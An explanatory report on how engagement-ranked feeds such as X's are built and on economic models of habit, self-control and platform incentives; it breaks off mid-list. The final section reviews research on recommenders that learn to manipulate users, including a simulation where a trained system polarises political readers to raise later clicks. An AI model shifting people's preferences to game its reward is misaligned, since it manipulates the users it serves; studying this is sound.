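# How engagement-optimising recommender systems produce user dependence and behavioural vulnerability

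## How feeds are ranked, and what dependence and vulnerability mean

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. They pick the posts in a social media feed, the next clip in a short-video app such as TikTok, and the goods on the front page of an online shop. Many learn from engagement, which means recorded activity such as watch time, clicks, likes, comments and return visits. Many companies also tune these systems to increase engagement.

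Researchers, regulators and courts disagree about what that tuning does to users. Much of the concern is about dependence, where people may return to a service so often and so automatically that they struggle to cut down. Others may want to leave but stay because their friends or customers are there. Consumer lawyers also worry that a company that can predict a person's responses may be able to sell to them when they are easiest to persuade. Heavy use alone cannot settle these questions, because people also spend hours on things they like, and a system that predicts responses well will often show them what they want.

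### Building a feed

Unlike most of its rivals, X (formerly Twitter) has published much of its ranking code, so its For You feed makes a convenient example. When someone opens the feed, the software first fetches their recent activity and the list of accounts they follow, according to the documentation that X (2026) released with its code in May. It then gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from followed accounts, and the rest come from accounts the user doesn't follow. To find the latter, the software runs a similarity search. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for every post. The software multiplies the user's list by each post's list, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The posts with the highest totals become candidates.

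Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced X's 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline and estimated the pool at about 1,700 posts. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

Next, a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, uses the user's history to estimate how likely the user is to perform each of a list of actions on each remaining post. X's May documentation lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, enlarging a photo, watching a video, lingering on the post (which engineers call "dwell") and following the author, as well as unwelcome responses such as muting, blocking and reporting. X wrote that it had eliminated every hand-engineered feature from the system, so the model learns what counts as relevant from what users did before.

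The software then combines the predictions into a ranking score, the number by which the feed orders its items. X uses a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that estimating a reaction is a forecasting task, while deciding how much it is worth is a judgment by the platform.

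X has changed how it weights user actions. In the code it released in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. A new release in January 2026 listed the predicted actions but left out the weights (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). X published weights again that August, when Bell (2026) reported in *X is testing a tool* that the company was opening more of its ranking code. According to Li and Gao, the reply weight had fallen to 5.0. An unsigned blog analysis of the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, gives the same base weight for a reply. It counts about sixty predictions and lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 20 for copying a post's link and 0.004 for each second a user is expected to spend on a post.

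People often misread such numbers. The weights multiply a prediction about one viewer; they do not multiply the likes or reports that a post has already collected. This also makes the dwell weight less negligible than it looks. If the model puts the chance of a like at 1%, the like term adds 0.005 to the score, and a second and a quarter of expected dwell adds just as much. (The comparison covers the coefficients only. As the blog's author warns, the way X normalises its predictions could change how much each term counts in practice.)

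X then adjusts the summed score. It multiplies the score of a second post by the same author by 0.625, and the scores of later posts by smaller factors, so that one prolific account cannot fill the feed. It also cuts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by a quarter.

A ranker gets data only on what people see, so if it showed only its top-scoring items, it would learn little about the rest. Platforms therefore also try out some lower-scoring items. X's code can move one post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, up to about fifteenth place. The code also contains a more elaborate method, called a multi-armed bandit, which is off by default. For each new post, it draws a plausible like rate at random from the range consistent with the data so far, then promotes the post with the highest draw. A post with very little data has a wide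 range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw.

The last step is retraining, in which engineers update the models using logs of what people did with the items they were shown. Meta's *Friend Bubbles* (2026) describes such a loop for Facebook Reels, a short-video feature where small bubbles mark the videos that a viewer's friends have interacted with. The models are trained on data about how viewers respond to the bubbles, and the ranking formula includes the probability that a viewer engages with a video after seeing a bubble. Over many rounds, a feed built this way will tend to show more of whatever held attention before. Nobody can tell from the logs alone whether a person already had a taste for something or the feed created it, because the person watches more in either case.

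X's code is good evidence of how such a system is built, but weaker evidence of its settings on a given day. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that is missing from the 2025 release. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published. Platforms change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted about the 2023 release.

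Ranking by expected viewing time predates all of this code. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described a YouTube ranker that predicted watch time, and *Beyond a Scalar* (2026), a paper on watch-time prediction, still cites it. TikTok's version became public when Smith reported on an internal document in *How TikTok reads your mind* for the New York Times. The simplified formula that Gizmodo Australia reproduced from it is also a weighted sum, combining predictions of likes, comments, playing time and whether the user plays the video at all.

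### A worked score

Suppose a video app scores each clip like this:

score = P(like) + 2 × P(comment) + 0.05 × expected seconds watched

The weights are invented for illustration and come from no real platform. The app has two clips to choose between.

| Clip | P(like) | P(comment) | Expected seconds | Score without watch time | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 12 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.12 + 0.60 = 0.72 |
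| B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 24 | 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07 | 0.07 + 1.20 = 1.27 |

Clip B ranks first, although the viewer is less than a third as likely to like it as clip A. Without the watch-time term, A would rank first, by 0.12 to 0.07. B would still rank first with any weight above about 0.0042 per second, a twelfth of the weight in the formula, because watch times are in the tens of seconds while the probabilities here are a few hundredths.

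Li and Gao call this property of weighted sums "engagement fungibility", meaning that a large amount of one predicted response can make up for the absence of another at a fixed rate. They rebuilt X's 2023 ranker in a simulation to see how it spread posts from low-credibility sources. Changing the weights did little to reduce those posts' advantage and sometimes increased it. A rule that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes did help. They studied misinformation and did not measure overuse. But weighted sums work the same way in both cases, which suggests that a company worried about watch time outweighing other signals may need to change the form of its score as well as the weights.

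The 24-second figure doesn't show why the viewer stayed with clip B, which might be a recipe worth following or a quarrel the viewer would rather have missed. The figure is also an average, so the score would be the same if half the audience left at once and the other half stayed for 48 seconds.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that models trained only on likes, shares and watch time tend to favour short-term value and miss people's true interests. The company began asking a random sample of Reels viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. When Meta's earlier rules for inferring interest flagged a video as a match, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time. Meta then trained a small model to predict the survey answers and used its predictions in the ranking formula. In a test with more than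 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

Better matching and more engagement went together here, which counts against the idea that a feed must trade off pleasing people against keeping them watching. But the survey question covered only whether a video matched viewers' interests, and a viewer can truthfully say it did and still wish they had gone to bed an hour earlier.

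### Profiling from passive signals

Profiling is the automated use of personal data to infer a person's interests, states or likely behaviour. Some of this data comes from deliberate acts such as liking a post, which most people know affects what they see. People also linger on posts without deciding to, and the app records that too. On an app that shows one full-screen video at a time, every clip provides data because the person either stays or swipes away, so the app builds a detailed profile even of someone who has never liked or commented on anything.

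*UniFormer* (2026), an engineering paper about a short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users, reports over 50 billion interaction records a day, or roughly 125 per user. The engineers focused on four responses: an "effective view", a "long view", a like and a follow. The model uses a person's recent browsing, older behaviour relevant to the item being considered, and a compressed record of the person's interests over their whole time on the service.

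X's system also combines a lasting representation of each user with their recent activity, so a change in what someone clicks on can alter the next batch of candidates without erasing the older profile.

These profiles consist mostly of embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose individual entries usually have no plain meaning, rather than labels such as "lonely" or "short of money". A model can still pick up patterns that correlate with a person's state. If somebody watches one sort of video for much longer after midnight, and the model's inputs reflect the time of day, its predictions may shift after midnight even though no engineer defined a category for tired people. How far real systems do this has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from their general design.

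### Infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications

Ranking determines which items come next, but how much a person has to do to see them depends on the interface. With infinite scroll, the app loads more items as the user nears the bottom of the screen, so the feed has no last page where stopping would be natural. This works smoothly when plenty of ranked items are available. X's software can temporarily store up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and can reuse them if the user refreshes within that time, without running the whole search again.

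Autoplay starts the next video unless the user intervenes, so continuing is the default. It also makes watch time a less reliable measure of interest, because someone who has put the phone down while a video runs, or hasn't got round to closing the app, adds to it much as an absorbed viewer does. A ranker trained on watch time may count some of that inertia as interest unless engineers correct for it.

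Push notifications reach people who have closed the app. A message that a friend has posted, or that a stranger has replied, gives them a reason to open it again, and when they do, they see a newly ranked feed. The visit supplies more data for the next ranking. A platform can also personalise the notifications, choosing each message and when to send it based on the predicted chance that the person will respond.

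Regulators call features like these, along with highly personalised feeds, "addictive design" when they may foster compulsive use. The features probably depend on each other for their effect. Few people would scroll for long through an endless list of dull posts, and a well-chosen feed that stopped after twenty items would give readers a moment to reconsider. An experiment that switches off autoplay but leaves the ranking unchanged therefore tests only one part of the combination.

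### Why advertising rewards time

Most social media and video feeds are free to use and make their money from advertising. Their advertising revenue is roughly the number of users, times the hours each spends, times the ads shown per hour, times the price per ad. If the other terms stay the same, revenue rises with the hours people spend. A person who sees one ad every two minutes will see 20 in a 40-minute session and 30 in an hour. Longer sessions also give the ranker more responses to learn from.

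Engineers measure success in ways that fit this incentive. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, 2025) reported that a new ranker at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou raised total time in the app by 1.39% and a seven-day measure of user retention by 0.196%, and described both as substantial improvements. For someone who spends two hours a day in an app, 1.39% is about 100 seconds a day. A user wouldn't notice that, but a company with hundreds of millions of daily users does, and it can make many such changes in a year.

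Still, time is only one of the four terms in the identity. Ads sell for more when viewers buy things, so an hour of listless scrolling may be worth less to an advertiser than ten minutes of looking for a new bicycle. Users who feel worn out may leave for good. Subscription services earn nothing directly from an extra hour of use, and shops want purchases. Services funded by advertising do have an incentive to lengthen sessions, but its strength depends on the business.

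### Heavy use, habit and addiction

Everyday talk of "addiction" to an app runs together several conditions, which call for different evidence.

Heavy use refers only to how much someone uses a platform. Someone who manages a shop's social media accounts may spend six hours a day on them and be glad to stop at five o'clock. Usage records measure those hours well but don't show the reason for them.

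Habit formation means that using a service today increases a person's desire or tendency to use it later. Someone who has checked a feed in every lift for a year may reach for the phone without thinking when the doors close. Such habits are not necessarily bad, and many people who habitually read the news at breakfast would not want to lose the habit.

A self-control problem is a gap between how much a person uses a service and how much they would choose in advance to use it. Someone who plans to spend 30 minutes in the evening but regularly spends 90 has a gap of an hour. Heavy use that matches the person's plan is not a self-control problem. The gap can exist without habit formation, if a feed is hard to stop using once opened but yesterday's session has no effect on today's.

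In this report, dependence means that a person's past use has made their present use more likely and that they find it hard to cut back. This definition includes many people who are nowhere near a clinical diagnosis, but it does not include many heavy users.

In survey research, problematic use means scoring above a threshold on a questionnaire about loss of control, conflict with other parts of life, and distress. The share of people who qualify depends on the questions and the threshold. A high score does not identify the cause, because depression or loneliness may come before the scrolling.

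Addiction in the clinical sense is narrower. It involves compulsive behaviour that continues despite serious harm and interferes with a person's ability to function. The two main diagnostic manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, recognise gambling disorder but not social media addiction or a general internet addiction. ICD-11 also includes gaming disorder, whose main features are impaired control over gaming, growing priority for it over other activities, and continuation despite harm. DSM-5 lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs further study.

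Social media addiction has no formal diagnosis, so headline figures for "social media addicts" almost always depend on a cut-off score in a questionnaire. People may still suffer without a diagnosis, and psychiatrists disagree about whether excessive internet use is a disorder of its own or a sign of others, such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or depression. An experiment can show that people form habits, or that they behave differently from how they planned, without showing that anyone is ill.

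### Lock-in and consumer vulnerability

Lock-in means that a user stays with a service they would rather quit or swap for a rival, because they would lose too much by leaving. The loss often depends on other people still using the service. A parent may keep an account only because the football club announces its matches there, and would delete it if all the other parents did the same. Someone who sells through a platform may lose their followers by moving, and a rival's feed starts without the history that the old one used to match posts to the user. Lock-in doesn't require an urge to scroll, so a person can be locked in to a service they barely use, or dependent on an app they could leave without harming their friendships or income.

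Consumer vulnerability is a reduced ability to protect one's own interests in a market. It may come from lasting traits, such as being very young or having a cognitive impairment, or from temporary circumstances, such as grief, debt or a bad night's sleep. If temporary circumstances count, nearly everybody is vulnerable at some point, though the legal tests are often narrower. A system that profiles users to predict purchases could show offers more prominently at such moments because a sale is more likely, even if nobody designed it to target vulnerable people. Dependence can itself be one of these circumstances, since a person who has trouble closing an app sees more of its offers, often late in the evening.

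## Economic models of habit, self-control and platform incentives

Economists were modelling addictive goods long before social media existed, and much of the later work builds on *A Theory of Rational Addiction* by Becker and Murphy (1988). They argued that even people addicted to cigarettes or heroin usually consider the future and choose what they prefer on balance. Many later theorists dispute this account of choice but accept Becker and Murphy's account of habit.

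### The habit stock

Becker and Murphy gave each person a stock of past consumption, S, which grows with use and fades over time. Counted in days, it follows this equation:

S(t+1) = (1 − d)S(t) + C(t)

Here C(t) is the number of hours the person spends on day t, and d is the share of the stock that fades each day. If d is 0.5, an hour of use today adds 1 to the stock tomorrow, 0.5 the next day and 0.25 the day after that. Becker and Murphy wrote the equation in continuous time, but the daily form is easier to use for apps. Xu, Yi and colleagues fitted a version of it to short-video logs in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026).

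A larger stock of past use can make another hour of use more attractive, which psychologists call reinforcement. It can also leave the person worse off overall, so that the same hour satisfies them less than before (tolerance). Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if using more now leads them to use more later. Their definition covers jogging and religion as well as liquor and gambling, and they count an addiction as harmful only if the stock lowers the person's later wellbeing or earnings.

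The people in this model know how habits work and count future harm as part of the price. A smoker who pays 50 cents for a cigarette and expects it to cause two dollars' worth of ill health later acts as if it cost $2.50, and smokes it only if it seems worth that much. On this view, a person can use something heavily, habitually and harmfully without making a mistake. Critics objected that real addicts are often miserable, but Becker and Murphy replied that people often take up addictive goods because of a divorce, a death or a lost job, and would be even unhappier without them.

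Strong habits can also be unstable in the model. Consumption keeps climbing if it starts slightly above some level and falls to zero if it starts slightly below. That would explain why people tend either to smoke a fair amount or not at all, and why strong addictions end "cold turkey". The model also implies that a few stressful months can leave someone permanently addicted, because the stock of past consumption they build up outlasts the stress.

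### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest for a user who ignores the future altogether. Suppose this user spends x hours a day on an app, where

x = a + wS

The number a is the pull of the app with no habit, and w is how strongly the habit stock adds to it. If use is steady, the stock gains x each day and loses dS, so S = x/d. Putting that into the first equation gives

x = a / (1 − w/d)

If a = 1 and d = 0.5, a user with no habit effect (w = 0) spends 1 hour a day on the app. With w = 0.25, the user spends 2 hours. Temptation then adds 0.3 to a, representing time that the user would rule out if choosing in advance.

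| | No habit (w = 0) | Habit (w = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Without temptation | 1.0 hour | 2.0 hours |
| With temptation of 0.3 | 1.3 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Added by temptation | 0.3 hours | 0.6 hours |

Habit doubles the effect of temptation, because the extra time a user spends today adds to the habit stock, which increases use the next day. This doubling takes time because the stock adjusts gradually. A new user with no habit stock and no temptation spends 1 hour on the first day, 1.25 on the second and about 1.44 on the third, closing a quarter of the remaining gap to 2 hours each day. If a redesign removed the temptation for an established user, daily use would drop immediately from 2.6 hours to 2.3 and then fall gradually towards 2, so a one-day experiment would measure only half the effect.

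These numbers are invented, and the multiplier is very sensitive to them. It is 5 at w = 0.4. At w = 0.5 the habit grows as fast as it fades, so the formula gives no steady level of use, and use would climb until sleep or work limited it.

The table shows only that habit makes an existing self-control problem bigger. The second hour in the example is not overuse in itself.

### Present bias

Present bias is one account of where the temptation comes from. In Becker and Murphy's model, people discount the future at a steady rate, so a plan that looks best on Monday still looks best on Tuesday. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, kept the habit stock and changed the discounting. If U(t) is how well off the person is on day t, their user values the future as

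U(t) + β[δU(t+1) + δ²U(t+2) + …]

The factor δ measures ordinary patience. The extra factor β, which is below 1 for a present-biased person, reduces the weight of everything in the future.

Suppose β is 0.7 and δ is 1, and that another half-hour of videos tonight brings 8 units of pleasure and causes 10 units of tiredness tomorrow. Asked the day before, the person multiplies both by 0.7, compares 5.6 with 7 and decides to go to bed. In the evening, the pleasure is immediate and counts in full, so the person now compares 8 with 7 and keeps watching. They have learned nothing new since the first decision, and if asked about the following night they would again choose to go to bed.

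Habit formation increases the effect of present bias, because much of the harm from an extra minute of watching comes later, through a stronger habit. A person following their own long-run plan would stop when the pleasure of another minute fell to the level of its later harm, but a present-biased person continues until it falls to β times that harm. If β is 0.7, they also watch the minutes whose pleasure is worth between 70% and 100% of their later harm, and each of those minutes makes it harder to stop the next evening.

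Gruber and Köszegi distinguish "sophisticated" users, who know they will give in tomorrow and may pay for a way to stop themselves, from "naive" users, who keep expecting to behave better tomorrow. They cite figures suggesting that many young smokers are naive. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% of those who said this had quit by then.

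The two theories are hard to tell apart from what people buy. Gruber and Köszegi studied birth records from 1989 to 1996, which noted how much mothers smoked, and found that smoking fell after a state announced a cigarette tax but before the tax took effect. So smokers look ahead, unlike the wholly short-sighted user in the worked example. But a present-biased smoker would also cut down before a price rise, and the data couldn't distinguish that person from Becker and Murphy's rational addict. The two theories imply very different taxes. If smokers are consistent over time, the government should tax only the harm they do to others. Gruber and Köszegi calculated that with even modest present bias, the best tax was at least a dollar a pack higher.

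Better evidence comes from offering people limits on their own future behaviour. These limits make an option they plan to avoid less attractive. That is useful to sophisticated present-biased people, who foresee that they will be tempted to abandon their plans, but not to people who would stick to their plans anyway. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, in *Digital Addiction* (2022), used such limits in estimating that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

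### One user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) examines what a company should conclude from watching present-biased users give in to temptation. In their model, the platform wants to make its users happy but sees only how long they stay.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. While still interested, it gets an average value v from each item, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Every item also takes up time worth W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability p, an item appeals to it and the user goes on to the next one, regardless of what the reflective self would choose. They call p "moreishness", a term borrowed from snacks such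 as crisps.

A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts as long as the reflective self is interested, which averages 1/(1 − q) items, each with a net benefit of v − W. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going. This averages p/(1 − p) further items, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

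average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self stays away and both figures are zero.

Extending either phase makes the session longer, but only extending the first adds benefit. In an invented example, W is 1 and v is 1.5.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0.923 | 0 | 13 | 6.5 |
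| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who tested the second and third feeds against the first would see session length rise by 30% with both, even though one makes the user better off and the other removes more than half of the benefit. If the engineer kept raising p, sessions would lengthen to 15 items, where the benefit would be zero, and then the user would abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

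In practice, a gripping video is often also a good one. Suppose that raising p also raises the value of each item, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. With q still at 0.90, the benefit now rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls even as sessions keep getting longer, and reaches zero when p is just under 0.9 and the average session is nearly 19 items. A platform could therefore see longer sessions go with happier users for years, and then keep lengthening sessions after that had stopped being true.

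Solving this problem requires evidence besides behaviour, such as answers to surveys like the one Meta gave Reels viewers. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophy paper, describes the same problem in terms of second-order desires, which are wants about one's own wants. A click doesn't show whether someone is glad to want a video or wishes they didn't want it.

The model leaves out habit, since yesterday's session has no effect on today's p. Users in the model are also protected because their reflective self decides whether to open the app and correctly predicts how a visit will go on average. A person who opens a feed without thinking has lost some of that protection and could keep using an app that makes them worse off.

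### Platforms that choose how addictive to be

Most platforms have rivals and do not act purely in users' interests. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models competing platforms that each choose an "addictiveness" level, d (not the fading rate d above). Raising d makes the service less valuable to join but makes each extra minute on it more valuable to the user. Platforms earn revenue in proportion to the time the user spends on them. The user sees every platform's choice, decides which to join, and then divides a limited amount of time among them.

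Competition can make platforms less addictive, because users who have an alternative can refuse a bad service. But it can also make them more addictive, because a platform can take time from its rivals by becoming harder to put down. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how scarce users' time is.

Ichihashi and Kim illustrate this with a user who gets 1 − e^−(a−d) from spending time a on a platform and pays 0.5 for each unit of time. Solving their equations for two amounts of available time gives these results:

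| Time available | Addictiveness, one platform | Addictiveness, two platforms | User's gain, one platform | User's gain, two platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

A user with 0.6 units of time spends all of it on a service even without addictive features, so a monopolist has no reason to add them. Two platforms add them to compete for shares of that time, leaving the user worse off despite having twice as many services. When the user has 0.9 units, a monopolist adds addictive features to capture time the user would otherwise keep, and competition limits this. People with jobs and children may be closer to the first case and teenagers on a long holiday closer to the second, but the theory alone cannot establish which case applies.

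Several remedies follow from the same reasoning. A cap on daily use can lower addictiveness because it removes the spare time that platforms would compete to fill. Platforms that charge a flat fee have no incentive to be addictive, but users aren't always better off, because the fee can cancel out their gains. If addictive features are costly enough to develop, every platform can earn more if all of them agree to limit those features.

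*Why Efficient Reforms Fail* (2026) describes how a company that drops infinite scroll or autoplay while its competitors keep them risks losing users' time and advertising revenue. The paper makes a theoretical case for banning such features outright, on the ground that people and firms stick with the status quo even when a fine makes it more expensive. That conclusion depends on how strong the attachment to the status quo is, since a large enough fine would presumably lead most companies to drop the features.

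Ichihashi and Kim assume that users are rational and see what each platform has done. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) replaces some of these users with people who ignore the harm that content does to them, and lets one platform be stronger than the other. The outcome that is best for users never arises in this model. Moving people off the dominant platform can hurt them, because platforms may respond by showing more harmful content. Reducing the share of users who ignore the harm leads both platforms to amplify harmful content less. A regulator relying on competition alone would therefore have to check whether platforms were competing by showing more harmful content.

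UNSW BusinessThink's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)* describes a model in which users compete for likes and followers. One person gains status only when others lose it, so everyone works harder at self-promotion with no gain to the group. A platform that makes its users care more about these comparisons can grow while leaving them worse off, even if they all have perfect self-control.

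### Platforms that know what looks good

A person can also lose out by misjudging a product. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2025) models a platform that offers a user one product at a time. Each product is good or bad, and some bad ones are "glossy", meaning that at first they show no sign of being bad. The paper's examples include mobile games that let new players win early and then sell them extras.

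The user learns from experience. As long as nothing goes wrong, their confidence in a product rises, and so does the price the platform can charge. Without big data, the platform knows no more than the user and offers whichever product the user thinks best until bad news about it arrives. With big data, the platform can tell from similar customers' behaviour which products are glossy.

Suppose a user thinks two products are each 50% likely to be good, and that half of all bad products, but no good ones, start out glossy. The platform's data show that the first product is glossy and the second isn't. The first is then certainly bad and the second is two-thirds likely to be good, so an honest adviser would recommend the second.

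The platform's choice depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off in days, the user will soon discover that the first product is bad and stop paying, so the platform earns more by offering the second. In this case, the data help both the platform and the user. If the gloss lasts for years, the first product is the safer source of revenue, because the user won't discover its flaws for a long time, whereas the second has a one-in-three chance of disappointing the user early. The platform therefore sells the product it knows to be bad, at a price that rises with the user's misplaced confidence. When gloss is long-lasting and the products initially look about equally good to the user, a wider range makes things worse, because the platform is more likely to find a glossy product.

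Manipulation depends on users not realising what the platform knows. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that if users took being offered anything other than their favourite as a sign of manipulation, the platform could be unable to use its information at all. They think most people don't understand what platforms can infer. This is plausible, but users may grow warier with time, and the paper leaves open whether manipulation would still work if they did.

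This model does not include temptation or habit. A customer with strong self-control is as exposed as anyone else, so a tool that limits screen time would do little to protect them.

### When engagement does reveal value

There is also a strong case that personalised recommendations benefit users. People know a good deal about what they like, so choosing to spend an hour a day on cookery videos is decent evidence that someone enjoys them. Personalised ranking also saves people from searching through things they don't want. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who estimated that personalised rankings brought users substantial gains over a plain bestseller list, though the gains were unevenly shared. Economists usually infer such gains from people's choices, so the estimate partly assumes that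 choices reflect wellbeing. That assumption is safer for a purchase, which requires money and a moment's thought, than for watching the next video in an autoplaying feed.

Depending on their assumptions, the models in this section can imply that platforms harm users or benefit them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users benefit more as engagement rises if p is zero and longer sessions come from longer-lasting interest. When Ichihashi and Kim consider features that make a service both better and harder to leave, competition improves quality. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the platform helps its users if gloss fades fast.

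Much of the disagreement is therefore about the last few minutes of use. A person can get great value from an app overall but none from those minutes, so surveys in which people say they would hate to lose an app don't settle whether they overuse it. In the two-self model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so that decision is a better guide to value than the length of the visit. A company that ranked content by return visits would have some protection against moreishness until the visits became automatic.

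The other key assumption is what users know when they choose. Becker and Murphy's addict foresees the habit, and Ichihashi and Kim's user sees how addictive each service is before joining, so platforms have to offer such users something worthwhile. Without that foresight, platforms have much less reason to limit how addictive their services are. They can more easily keep users on a poor deal if those users learn slowly or can't trace a bad night's sleep to a particular design.

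Some people would also object to treating the long-run self as the real one, because the self who wants to stay up watching videos is the same person, and a life run entirely by the planner might be joyless. Gruber and Köszegi have a good answer for the case they study. They show that a small tax on an addictive good, with the money returned to the user, makes each of the person's successive selves better off by its own judgment. Today's self gives up a little use that it barely valued, and gains more from the restraint of all the later selves. The result requires β to be below 1, because a user with no present bias would only lose from the tax.

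## Algorithms that learn to change their users: theory and simulation

In the economic models, a company decides how addictive to make its service. A learning algorithm might make a service addictive without anyone deciding that it should, if its training rewards return visits and it can get more of them by changing what people want. When recommendations change what a user wants, researchers call the change an induced preference shift. The theoretical argument for such shifts is fairly simple. Most of the evidence comes from simulated users, though companies have published some results from real ones.

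### The next click and the long run

A ranker that scores each post only by the responses predicted for it is "myopic", because it ignores how today's posts affect tomorrow's responses. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead trains software by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a long series of decisions. In a feed, the reward might be minutes watched or a visit the next day. Training searches for a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to show in each situation, that maximises the expected value of

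r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, the system is myopic. The closer γ is to 1, the more later rewards count.

Suppose a viewer finishes half of all cookery clips, whatever came before. At first the viewer finishes only 30% of clips of people quarrelling, but each one shown raises that chance by 10 percentage points, up to 80%. These invented numbers give the following totals:

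| Clips shown | Finished, cookery only | Finished, quarrels only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

In this example, a system trained to maximise total reward over ten clips shows only quarrels, while a myopic system, which considers only the immediate reward from each clip, never shows them. The first system earns its extra reward by giving the viewer a taste for quarrels. The calculation would be the same if the clips were of opera and the viewer slowly came to love it, so the reward doesn't distinguish education from manipulation. Long-run training can also serve tastes that people already have, for instance by spacing out similar clips so that viewers don't tire of them.

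### Incentives to change the audience

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a recommender can become more accurate by making its users easier to predict, as well as by getting better at predicting them. It might change people's interests or drive away users whose clicks are hard to guess. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if the algorithm behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and shows that apparently harmless changes to training can cause the algorithm to start acting on it.

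One of their tests is a game that an agent plays against its own past self. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. Cooperating therefore represents changing the environment now to profit later. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the agent should have defected, and with ordinary training it did. They then added an outer loop that ran many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward and γ had not changed.

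Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing users a topic always raised their interest in it, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much they liked the top article. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually shrunk to a single type of user. The researchers had built the shift into the simulation, so their finding is that the outer loop amplified it.

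Ordinary product testing resembles this outer loop. If engineers compare several ranking formulas for a month and keep the one with the best retention, they could select a formula that raises retention by changing users, even if every model inside it predicts only the next click.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) formalises this worry as "user tampering". Tampering is "learnable" if a system can raise its expected reward by influencing a user's preferences. The system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences.

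Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that chose 30 political articles for each user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Citing research on polarisation, they assumed that articles from the opposing side would make users more partisan. The trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring what a left-wing user liked. It then showed mostly right-wing articles for another quarter, although the user rarely clicked on them, and mostly left-wing ones for the rest. Right-wing users were shown mostly left-wing articles before right-wing ones, while centrists were shown what they already liked.

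In the middle phase, showing seven right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses the system about 2.1 clicks (7 × 0.3). It recovers them if the user becomes just 14 percentage points more likely to click on each of the last 15 articles.

A crude alternative, which picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then used only the most-clicked source, earned similar rewards. A company would therefore lose little by ruling out tampering, but repeated training runs kept producing the tampering policy.

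### Estimating shifts before a launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that companies predict how a new recommender will change people before they release it. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect logs of what earlier recommenders offered each user and what the user chose.
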